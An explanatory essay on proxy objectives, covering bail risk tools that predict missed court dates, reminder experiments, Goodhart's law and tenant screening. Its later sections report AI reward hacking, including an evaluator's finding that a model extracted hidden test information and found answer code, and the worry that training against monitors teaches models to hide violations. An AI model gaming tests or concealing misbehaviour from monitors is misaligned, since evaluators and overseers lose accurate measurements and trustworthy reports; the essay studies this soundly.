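| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| A missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |

A defendant can score up to seven points, five of them for past missed court dates. The tool then converts the total to a scale from one to six.

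Staff can find all nine features in official records without interviewing the defendant, which makes the PSA cheap to run. But the tool therefore has no information about the person's job, home or family, which American bail laws often direct judges to consider. As Gouldin explains, legislators tried to list possible causes of flight, such as having the money to leave or nothing to stay for. The developers of risk tools instead looked for factors that correlate with missed court dates, and past missed dates predict future ones well.

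Courts differ in how they record missed dates. Some log a failure to appear as soon as a defendant is absent. Others call the family first, offer another chance, and log a failure only if the judge issues a warrant. Two defendants who behaved identically can therefore have different risk scores.

### Three kinds of missed date

Gouldin divides defendants who miss court into three categories. *True flight* means leaving the area where the court has authority. *Local absconding* means staying nearby but deliberately and persistently hiding from the court, for example by avoiding jobs or benefits that would reveal an address. *Low-cost nonappearance* covers everyone else, such as people who forgot the date, fell ill, had no childcare or could not follow the paperwork. Some of these absences are deliberate, as when a man skips a hearing to keep his job but can easily be found at work.

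Different measures prevent different kinds of missed court dates. A judge worried about flight can take away a passport or order electronic monitoring. A person who hides locally may need close supervision. These measures do little for someone who wrote down the wrong date.

National figures suggest that most missed court dates are not flight. Of felony defendants released before trial in large American counties in 2009, 17% missed at least one hearing. Thirteen per cent of all those released missed a hearing but returned within a year, and 3% were still missing after a year. (The last two figures don't add up to 17% because of rounding.)

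The 3% doesn't measure flight either. The statisticians counted people as fugitives whether or not they had left the area, and some may have been missing only because nobody looked for them. But anyone who fled and was back in court within the year counts among the 13%. The data can't show how many defendants fled, and the federal government has not published newer national figures.

Missed court dates were least common among people charged with murder (5%) and most common among those charged with stealing vehicles (28%). One might expect the opposite if fear of punishment explained most absences. The comparison is only weak evidence against that explanation, though, because judges release few people accused of murder and presumably choose the ones they trust.

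According to Gouldin, no existing tool measures flight. She suggests that developers focused on predicting violence and gave less thought to missed dates, which courts already recorded. A broad target is also easier to predict, so developers can claim more success.

Better records of flight are possible. One study that Gouldin cites examined alleged sex offenders who had crossed state or other borders. Half had travelled more than 370 miles, and 65% were living with friends or family when police caught them. Relatives may keep some defendants in town, but relatives elsewhere can give them somewhere to go.

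### A missed bus

In a hypothetical case, Ray has a nine o'clock hearing on a shoplifting charge. The early bus doesn't come, so he reaches the courthouse at eleven. By then the clerk has logged a failure to appear and the judge has issued a *bench warrant*, an order for police to arrest him. He returns the next morning, the judge cancels the warrant, and he later pleads guilty and pays a fine.

A year later, police arrest Ray for trespassing. He gets one point for his earlier conviction and two for the missed date, so he has three points. If the bus had been working, he would have had one. APPR's *How the PSA Works* shows that a missed date also counts towards the score that predicts a new arrest, so Ray now looks more dangerous too. The judge sets bail at $1,000. Ray doesn't have it, and he loses his job while he waits in jail.

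On the same day, the judge sees an importer accused of a large fraud. He has two passports, a house abroad and no criminal record. He gets no points towards the score for missed dates.

Neither score contains an error, and both may accurately forecast missed court dates. Suppose Ray has a 30% chance of a short absence and a 0.1% chance of fleeing, while the importer's chances are 3% and 2%. Ray is then about six times as likely to miss a date (30.1% against 5%). But if the court considers one flight as bad as fifty short absences, the expected harm from releasing Ray, measured in short absences, is 0.30 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.35. For the importer it is 0.03 + 50 × 0.02 = 1.03, almost three times as much, so ranking the two men by their chance of missing a date puts them in the wrong order.

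Adding a field for the reason Ray was absent could lead to a worse decision even though it would improve the forecast, as with the tenants' ages in the boiler model. If people who depend on buses miss more hearings, the field will raise his score in a model trained to predict missed dates. A sensible clerk with the same information would offer him an afternoon hearing.

There is a reasonable case for predicting missed court dates. Under many bail laws, judges consider whether a defendant will "appear", and some of these laws mention flight separately without defining it. Short absences also waste the time of judges, lawyers and witnesses. A court could use a forecast of missed dates to decide whom to remind or how many hearings to schedule in a morning. The target is misspecified when the court uses the same forecast to decide whom to jail, because very few of the predicted absences would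 be serious enough to justify detention.

### How many people go to jail for missing court

Ray went to jail on a new charge, but people can also be jailed just for missing a court date. Kang-Brown (2026), in *How many jail stays are due to missed court dates?*, estimated the national numbers for the Prison Policy Initiative, a research group that campaigns against mass incarceration. He searched the online booking records of 562 jails for terms such as "failure to appear" and scaled up the results. About 1,033,000 of the 7.9 million jail bookings in 2024 involved a missed date, and 546,000 of those involved no other charge. If people were not jailed for missing court, American jails would hold about 52,000 fewer people on any given day.

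Kang-Brown calls these figures lower bounds because some jails record such arrests under vague headings like "hold". But he also left out jails where no more than 1% of bookings mentioned a missed court date. If some of those jails hold very few people for missing court, the national estimate is too high. The total also depends on the 562 jails being typical of the rest, so it is a better guide to the scale than to the exact number.

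Detention doesn't guarantee attendance, either. People in jail still miss hearings, partly because transport from the jail to the court is unreliable.

### Other people miss court too

A study of ten years of cases in Philadelphia gives further reason to doubt that missed court dates measure flight risk. APPR's *Showing Up for Court*, an interview with two of the researchers, Megan Stevenson and Lindsay Graef, reports that defendants missed court in 19% of cases, while police officers missed it at least once in 31%. Victims missed court in 47% of cases, and in 69% of those involving domestic violence. Prosecutors and public defenders (state-provided lawyers for people who can't afford one) rarely missed court, because they work nearby and colleagues can stand in for them.

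The study found that other parties missed court in 53% of cases. This isn't quite comparable to the 19% for defendants, because a case has one defendant but may have several witnesses, and each additional person makes an absence more likely. The police figure has the same problem if several officers have to attend. Even so, these figures show that absence is common among people who have no reason to flee.

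Some officers miss court on purpose, for instance because they consider the arrest punishment enough or don't want to answer questions about their conduct. But many miss it because they work nights and sleep during court hours, or because their department sends them elsewhere. Graef concludes that much of what courts treat as a defendant's risk comes from the system's poor planning. A tool can't reveal this, because courts record when defendants miss court but have no way of tracking when police do.

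Stevenson goes further and calls the risk of a missed date "just a ruse for pretrial detention". A missing witness wastes as much time as a missing defendant and makes prosecutors twice as likely to drop the case, but courts almost never jail witnesses to make them appear. This is a strong argument against detaining people whose absences would do little harm, but a weaker one against detaining someone who would leave the country. A court can reschedule a hearing if a police officer misses it, but it usually can't try a defendant it can't find.

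### What a text message changes

If many defendants miss court simply because they forget, reminding them should help. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. The trial included 5,709 clients, whose charges ranged from breaches of supervision to felonies. Of these, 2,898 were randomly assigned to receive text messages seven days, three days and one day before each hearing, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese. The other 2,811 received none.

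| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| At least one warrant during the experiment | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jail for a missed date, with no new charges | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Reminders reduced both warrants at the first court date and jail by about a fifth. The result for jail is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points for the reduction. Jail is rarer than warrants partly because police seldom search for people who have missed court. They usually discover the warrant during an unrelated encounter, such as a traffic stop, and the judge may then release the person again.

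Earlier experiments with text messages gave mixed results. In one, warrants rose slightly, though the difference could easily have been chance. In another, missed first hearings fell by 39%. In New York City field studies described in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), a clearer summons form and text reminders cut missed dates by 13% to 21%. The same researchers found that ordinary people consider missed dates more intentional than criminal justice professionals do, and that this belief makes them less willing to support reminders and more willing to support punishment.

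The Santa Clara messages cost about 60 cents per defendant per case. Gouldin gives the cost of detention in New York City as $123 a day, which would pay for messages to about 200 people. But most of the warrants in Santa Clara would have been issued with or without reminders. A text doesn't give Ray a way to get to court, and some people don't have a reliable phone number. Of the 107 clients who opted out of the messages, 57 did so by replying that the office had the wrong number.

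### Predicting an outcome and changing it

The PSA predicts how often people with certain features miss court under existing conditions. The Santa Clara experiment estimated the effect of an intervention by comparing how often people missed court with and without a reminder. A court therefore can't tell from an accurate prediction alone which intervention would reduce missed dates.

Suppose 100 defendants all have a 30% chance of missing court. Fifty of them tend to forget dates, and the other fifty have no reliable transport, so each group will miss 15 hearings. Reminders would reduce the first group's total to 5 but wouldn't help the second. Free lifts would help the second group by the same amount, but not the first. The 30% score is calibrated for both groups, but the court can't use it to work out who needs a reminder and who needs a lift, and it doesn't show that anyone needs to be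 in jail.

The reminders in the experiment asked clients to confirm that they would attend. About half did, and 2.9% of them received a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who didn't confirm. A tool could therefore use a missing reply as a strong predictor. But replying may not have made anyone more likely to attend, because organised people with working phones are probably more likely both to reply and to come to court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that their study can't separate these explanations. They can draw conclusions about the effect of the reminders because clients were chosen at random to receive them, and the two groups were otherwise almost identical.

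The same problem affects an older result from Coconino County, Arizona, which Gouldin cites as evidence for telephone reminders. A quarter of defendants who received no call missed court, compared with 21% of those for whom the caller left a message on an answering service and 6% of those the caller spoke to. The 6% rate is probably low partly because people who answer the phone are more likely to come to court anyway.

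Federal law requires judges to choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably ensure a defendant's return to court. To do that, a judge has to know how likely the defendant is to return if given a reminder, supervision or travel restrictions. But as Gouldin notes, risk assessment tools estimate only what the risk would be if the court did nothing.

### Zombie predictions

Interventions can also make a tool's predictions wrong. Logan Koepke and David Robinson, who study technology in bail reform, use the term *zombie predictions* for forecasts that rely on data from before a reform and so reflect court conditions that no longer exist.

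Suppose a tool correctly predicted that 12.1% of the Santa Clara clients would get a warrant at their next hearing. If everyone then received reminders, the rate would fall to 9.7%, and the tool's prediction would be too high by a quarter. A judge relying on it might detain people who were likely to attend because they got a text reminder. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that many existing tools may have this fault, because developers trained them on hearings for which defendants received no reminders.

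Reducing every score by a fifth would correct the average but leave defendants ranked in the same order, as with the Dutch tool OxRec. Reminders presumably help forgetful people much more than people who are hiding, so scores should fall a lot for some defendants and hardly at all for others.

Retraining the model on recent cases is a better solution, but collecting them takes time. The data will still be incomplete, because a court never learns whether the people it detained would have come back. Past missed dates also remain on people's records. If a woman forgot a hearing before her county introduced reminders, the PSA gives her two points for it during the first two years and one point after that, even though the county has since dealt with the cause.

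### The case for the tools

A flawed tool may still be better than an unaided judge. Gouldin credits the PSA with several improvements over competing tools, including public factors and weights and separate scores for the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, which many tools combine. She argues that judges tend to overestimate risk and detain too many people because people notice when a released defendant does something terrible.

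Ludwig and Mullainathan, two economists who have worked on a bail algorithm for New York City, cite research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which found that judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. A defendant's freedom can therefore depend heavily on which judge is on duty, whereas a tool gives the same score to everyone with the same record.

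Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated an algorithm's decisions and found that it could do better than judges. Such a comparison is difficult because nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But if courts assign cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so researchers can compare the outcomes of their decisions.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 85 of 100 defendants, 13 of whom miss court, while a strict judge releases 60 of 100, and 6 miss court. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 85 and have an algorithm choose the 25 with the highest scores for detention. They know what all 85 did. If only 3 of the remaining 60 missed court, the algorithm has released as many people as the strict judge with half as many missed dates. (These numbers are invented.)

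The simulation is weaker evidence if the judge had a goal other than preventing missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that an algorithm may leave out some of the judge's goals, which economists call *omitted payoffs*. Ludwig and Mullainathan agree that the outcomes developers give to algorithms often represent those goals poorly. Ray is far more likely than the importer to miss a court date, so a judge who detains the importer and releases Ray looks incompetent if missed dates are the only measure. The decision was sensible if the judge was worried about flight. Some of the mistakes an algorithm appears to correct may therefore be cases in which the judge had a different goal or knew something that wasn't in the record.

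Even if judges consider outcomes that the simulation leaves out, two judges who see similar people and release very different numbers of them can't both be applying the same standard well. The evidence supports giving judges more consistent information, but a simulation that counts only missed court dates can't show how well an algorithm would prevent flight.

Better outcomes in courts that use the tools may come partly from other changes. APPR's guide reports that the PSA is associated with better outcomes when courts combine it with other improvements. If one of those improvements was a reminder service, the reminders could be responsible for much of the benefit.

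Predicting flight itself would also have limits, because flight is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 released defendants would flee, and a new tool flags 100 people, including 6 of those 10. That is six times as many as random flagging would catch on average. But a judge who detained all 100 would jail 94 people who would not have fled, almost 16 for each one who would have. Gouldin accepts that narrower categories are harder to predict, and would reserve jail for defendants whom no lesser measure can keep from leaving. For most people the tool flagged, taking away a passport would be easier to justify than jail.

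## How optimising a wrong objective widens the gap

Missed court dates are a poor proxy for flight even in ordinary cases. Other proxies match the intended goal well enough in ordinary cases and fail only when someone tries hard to raise them or relies on their most extreme values.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). "Target" here means a goal people try to reach, not the outcome a model predicts. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that the law covers several mechanisms.

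*Selection*, which means choosing the cases with the highest scores, is enough to cause some failures. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, so this beats picking at random, but the tallest applicant is unlikely to be the best player. Suppose a proxy equals the true value plus random noise, and the true value and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. Cases that score 10 points above average are on average only 5 points above it in true value, and cases that score 40 points above are only 20 points above. The gap grows from 5 points to 20, but higher-scoring cases are still better on average, so selecting on the proxy keeps helping.

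Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 10,000 tenants have reported faults to the council, and the number of calls each one makes closely matches the danger they are in, except for ten tenants whose faulty telephones redial hundreds of times. If the council visits the 1,000 tenants with the most calls, 990 of them are in the greatest danger. If it can visit only ten, it will visit the ten with faulty telephones, which is no better than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how common such extreme errors are. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimising the measure further is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. It would be harmful here if the faulty telephones belonged mostly to tenants with good heating.

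*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that adds the same amount to every score does not widen the gap, because the ranking stays the same.

Selecting for high values of a measure can also favour conditions in which the measure no longer predicts the intended outcome as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Its readings may predict damage well in ordinary weather but badly in hurricanes, and selecting only the highest readings will pick out mostly hurricanes.

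In the *causal* form, somebody acts on the proxy and breaks its link with the purpose. Tenants in danger ring back more often, so the council might tell its call-centre manager to reduce repeat calls. She can do that by making callers wait longer, which stops the calls but leaves the flats cold. This can happen without anyone being cynical. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a model that grades written answers and learns that long ones tend to be good, because informative answers are often long. Choosing answers by that grade then produces longer answers that are no better.

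The *strategic* form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial, involves other people with goals of their own. Their best-known example is the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. People who receive scores can manipulate a proxy in the same way. If word gets round that a second call brings an engineer, tenants with a dripping tap will ring twice, and the engineers will be busy with them instead of the eighty-four-year-old tenant who apologises for the bother and still rings only once. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the general point, now known as Campbell's law, that the more a number counts in social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

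Manheim and Garrabrant make a conceptual argument and give no data on how often people game scores. Some efforts to raise a score are also what the organisation wanted. For example, a borrower who starts paying her bills on time to improve her credit score has become more reliable.

### Splitting a budget with the wrong weights

How much is lost depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose, for example, that the council has 100 engineer-days to split between heating and electrical wiring, which matter equally. The benefit from each is the natural logarithm of the days it receives, so the first few days do the most good and each doubling adds the same amount. If heating gets *x* days, the total benefit is ln(*x*) + ln(100 − *x*), which is highest when each gets 50.

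The council can't measure this benefit, so it gives its scheduling program an objective based on complaints. Tenants notice a cold radiator but seldom notice bad wiring. If complaints give heating three times the weight of wiring, the program maximises 3 ln(*x*) + ln(100 − *x*). With logarithmic benefits, the best split is proportional to the weights, so the program assigns 75 days to heating and 25 to wiring. Compared with an even split, heating gains ln(75/50) = 0.41 and wiring loses ln(50/25) = 0.69, a net loss of about 0.29.

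| Weights on heating and wiring | Days for each | Loss of true benefit | Days that would do as much good if split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50 and 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 to 1 | 75 and 25 | 0.29 | 87 |
| 99 to 1 | 99 and 1 | 3.2 | 20 |
| Wiring left out | 100 and 0 | No limit | 0 |

Getting the weights wrong by a factor of three does as much harm as losing 13 of the 100 days. Leaving out wiring is far worse, because a logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero. A real loss would have some limit, although the loss from a fire in a block of flats would still be large.

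The starting point matters too. Suppose the council currently spends 10 days on heating and 90 on wiring, and the program moves one day at a time from wiring to heating. With weights of 3 to 1, the true benefit rises until the split is even and then falls, while the objective keeps rising until heating has 75 days. The council still ends up better off than it began. With weights of 99 to 1, the program continues past the same peak until the tenants are worse off than they were at the start. Anyone who checked the program halfway would have correctly concluded that it was working well.

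### When the objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about objectives that omit things a person cares about. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises that objective within the limits of the resources.

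If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The lowest possible value might be tolerable, so the main theorem adds a condition: changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some technical assumptions, such as that the benefits of the attributes add up. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem covers every method of optimisation, so better software doesn't prevent this.

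Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. As an invented starting point, suppose revenue and engagement quality are at 1 each and diversity and well-being are at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention to revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four values are at 5, then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being approach zero.

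Their main remedy is to replace the objective at regular intervals. At each step, the person works out which attributes would benefit most from extra resources and puts those in the objective. The robot optimises it for a short time, and then the person chooses again. In the budget example, the council would start with an objective that rewards only heating, since 10 days is far too few, and withdraw it when the split reached 50 and 50.

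Having a person revise the objective as the robot works is effective only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in, and never interferes with the person's ability to change the objective. The robot must also be efficient, meaning that it takes resources from an attribute the objective omits only to use them on one it includes. A robot that might wreck something for a negligible gain is safe only if the person switches it off immediately. A second remedy is to forbid the robot to change any omitted attribute. Gains in the objective would then be real gains, but somebody would need to enforce the ban even for attributes that nobody has listed.

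### Do the conditions hold?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper about the same model, Neth argues that the theorem's condition is wrong in two ways. First, it can hold when a proxy does no harm. In one example, happiness and beauty compete for resources, and total value is their sum. Maximising happiness alone leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Total value falls if the world began with 3 units of each, but rises slightly if it began with 2 of each. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty could fall low enough, and here it can't fall below zero.

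The condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Most people would accept that ordinary decisions have such a limit, and a proxy can still do damage within it.

Neth therefore suggests a different test, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every achievable outcome in which it falls to that minimum is worse than the present. If so, optimising the proxy fully will leave people worse off than doing nothing. This test is more useful because the people responsible for a decision can often judge whether it is met. A council need only ask whether any improvement in heating, however large, would make up for doing no work on wiring. The result still concerns the long run and doesn't establish when the harm begins.

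Neth is also sceptical about updating the objective. Choosing the right attributes at each step requires measuring all of them, along with how much each one matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that. A less demanding policy is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse. This needs only a rough sense of direction, but the damage may appear late or have another cause. Neglected wiring can look fine for years. (Other researchers would have the system infer the intended objective instead of following a fixed one.)

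Another option is to limit what the system can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. It also shows that, under certain conditions, a much simpler proxy can improve on the present situation if the agent's abilities are limited enough.

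### Ranking people and searching for ways to score

Credit scores, OxRec and the PSA only rank people. Neither they nor the boiler model can act on their own to change the outcomes they predict, such as whether a defendant misses court or a tenant calls a second time. For such tools, the pressure on the proxy comes mostly from people, who set thresholds, act on the scores or learn how to raise their own. Training adds some pressure too, because it fits the model more closely to its target. This is how adding tenants' ages to the boiler model took older tenants off the same-day list.

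An *agent* is a system that takes actions, often many in a row, to reach a goal. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. If the council put an agent in charge of the call centre and rewarded it for fewer repeat calls, the agent might try lengthening the queue. If that worked, training would reinforce it, even if nobody had thought of the trick beforehand. A scoring model with a wrong objective puts people in the wrong order, but an agent can also create situations that would not otherwise arise, and a more capable agent can find more of them.

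### Larger agents in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were among the first to study this effect systematically. They used four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19 in a city, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a *true reward* to represent the intended goal and at least one proxy reward, with nine proxies in total. Some proxies gave the right factors the wrong weights. Others measured the same idea differently, for example by using average speed in place of journey time, and one covered only part of the road.

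The researchers trained agents on the proxies, graded them on the true rewards, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some simulations they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its information. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt because the agent switched strategies at a certain size.

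In the clearest case, an agent controlled cars joining a busy motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, but larger networks stopped them permanently on the slip road because this raised the average speed. In an invented example, 20 cars would all travel at 90 km/h if one of them merged. If that car stays on the slip road, the other 19 can travel at 100 km/h, which raises the average over all 20 to 95 km/h, even though the passengers in the stationary car never arrive.

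In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated after training, so checking beforehand whether they matched would not have been much of a safeguard. They also tested programs that compared a new agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

The count of five failures depends on what the researchers took the purpose to be. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the danger was visible. In the diabetes simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was based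 on the cost of treatment, though a patient with good insurance might prefer the larger agent.

Not every proxy failed. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and collected more points anyway. But a few agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

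### Reward hacking in current models

*Reward hacking* occurs when a system raises its score by exploiting gaps in the objective instead of doing the task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the language models of 2022 too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, but considered it plausible that later ones would. By June 2026, reward hacking was frequent enough to spoil a major test.

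METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some tasks, the model extracted information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts:

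| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. METR relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

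Some of the methods broke explicit instructions. The written task therefore expressed the purpose better than the automatic scoring did, but the model's behaviour fitted the scoring. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. The test shows what GPT-5.6 Sol did on software problems, and is weak evidence of how it would behave if it made decisions about tenants or defendants.

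More capable models do not always cheat more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested mostly older models, found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a cheating rate of 0% and a success rate of 88.5%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest cheating rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of this research, compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, which cheated in only 0.6% of cases. This suggests that training for reward can encourage cheating, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining rates from different tests and does not conclude that larger models generally cheat more.

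*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later update from METR, describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Models continue to improve quickly where a program can check the answer but remain weaker where success takes judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Reinforcement learning works best with a score that a computer can calculate, so developers have a reason to use such scores even when they measure only part of what makes an answer good.

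The number of violations that a monitor catches is also a proxy, and developers who train a model to reduce it may teach the model to hide its violations better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If a future model appeared to cheat much less, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection.

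## Exceptions, overrides and appeals

Organisations often leave a flawed objective in place and rely on people to deal with the cases it gets wrong. Those people may write exceptions into the rule in advance, override a result before it takes effect, or hear appeals afterwards. How much they can correct depends on what they know about the case and what they think the decision is for.

### Rethinking a rule before deciding

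The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term *street-level bureaucrats* for police officers, teachers, judges and other officials who deal directly with the public. He argued that their decisions are an institution's real policy, even when they differ from the written rules. If police never stop drivers who go slightly too fast, the speed limit is in effect higher than the one on the signs. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) extends this idea to software that makes decisions about people.

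They argue that an official who meets a new kind of case can notice that it is new, ask what the rule is for, and adjust her understanding of it before she decides. A trained model's *decision boundary*, the line between one result and another, is set before the case arrives. The model applies that line, sometimes with great confidence, and its developers can move the line only after somebody has found the mistake.

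In 2008 mothers protested because Facebook had applied its ban on nudity to photographs of them breastfeeding. The company decided to allow such pictures, and its moderators then had to work out what counted as breastfeeding. The baby might not be eating, or there might be an older child, an adult or an animal at the breast. The moderators debated these cases as they came up and refined the rule. The software that Facebook later used to detect nudity removed photographs based on its training, with no such debate.

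Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that more training data would not solve this, because some combinations of facts are so rare that ten times as much data might add only one more example. Sending uncertain cases to a person helps more, but a model can be confident about a case because it failed to detect what is unusual about it. The council's boiler model gave the eighty-four-year-old tenant a score of 12%, well below the 40% threshold, so nobody would have flagged her report as uncertain.

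The theory assumes that a correction can come late, but even that may be too optimistic in her case. Developers get no signal to correct anything when the result matches the target, as hers did.

The theory is also too generous to officials, because it compares a thoughtful official with an algorithm's typical performance, and many officials apply rules without reflection. It describes the classifiers of 2019. A current language model can read a policy, the reasons for it and an account of the case before it answers, so it can at least attempt the step that Alkhatib and Bernstein thought only people could take.

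### Exceptions written in advance

Software can make exceptions if somebody writes them into the rule. The fullest evidence on how this works comes from *Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a study of tenant screening by Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon. They interviewed 88 landlords, property managers and executives of rental and screening companies in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. They chose some at random from rental websites and recruited others who were harder to find, such as small owners and senior executives.

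Every landlord had a reason to overlook some bad records, because an empty flat earns nothing. Small landlords mostly decided case by case, and might ring an applicant to ask why a lender had repossessed her car. Large landlords worked with screening companies to decide in advance which blemishes would count. In an interview with the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kiviat calls the results "systematic exceptions" because each one covers a category of people.

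Both groups were lenient if they thought the applicant was not at fault, had reformed, or had done something irrelevant to renting. Views of fault also changed over time. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people came to blame predatory lending for foreclosures, and landlords began to judge foreclosures less harshly.

According to Ari Waldman's review of the study for Jotwell, however, an exception had to meet two further conditions to be included in the software. One was that the executives who wrote the rules could imagine an innocent explanation without hearing from the applicant. Medical debt easily met this condition, since nearly everyone knows how an illness can ruin a family. Credit card debt usually did not, even though people often pay for a medical emergency with a credit card, as Greene points out in Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative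 records* (2025). Two patients with the same hospital bill could therefore get different decisions because one had charged it to a card.

The records also had to distinguish the forgivable cases from the others. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* (Karpinski, 2025) reports that the screening product CrimSAFE puts traffic accidents and vandalism in one category, so a landlord can't forgive the accidents without also forgiving the vandalism.

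Evictions were the hardest case. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 applicants have an eviction on file. Forty of them were blameless, and 2 of those 40 would fall behind on the rent, as would 15 of the other 60. A landlord who accepts a risk of up to 10% would take the blameless 40, whose risk is 5%, but the risk for the whole group is 17%. If the file contains only the word "eviction", a coded rule has to treat all 100 alike, so it rejects them all, including 38 blameless people who would have paid. Monica Douglas, whose landlord evicted her to house a relative, could explain this to a person, but a rule of that kind could not take her explanation into account.

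Large landlords also believed the law left them little choice. One turned away a woman with two children whose debts dated from her escape from an abusive relationship, and told the researchers that fair housing law required the same screening for everyone. Greene concludes in a companion article, *Getting to Home*, that landlords of all sizes share much the same moral views about debt but disagree about what fair treatment requires. As a standard alternative to rejection, some large landlords accepted certain applicants who could pay a double deposit. To make housing cheaper, California limited most deposits to one month's rent in 2024, which may have ended this option there.

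People also sometimes add exceptions that they know will make forecasts less accurate. Some screening companies told landlords that medical debt helps predict missed rent, but the landlords told them to leave it out anyway. The landlords also wanted to avoid punishing people for being ill, and the exception was a crude way to build that into the software.

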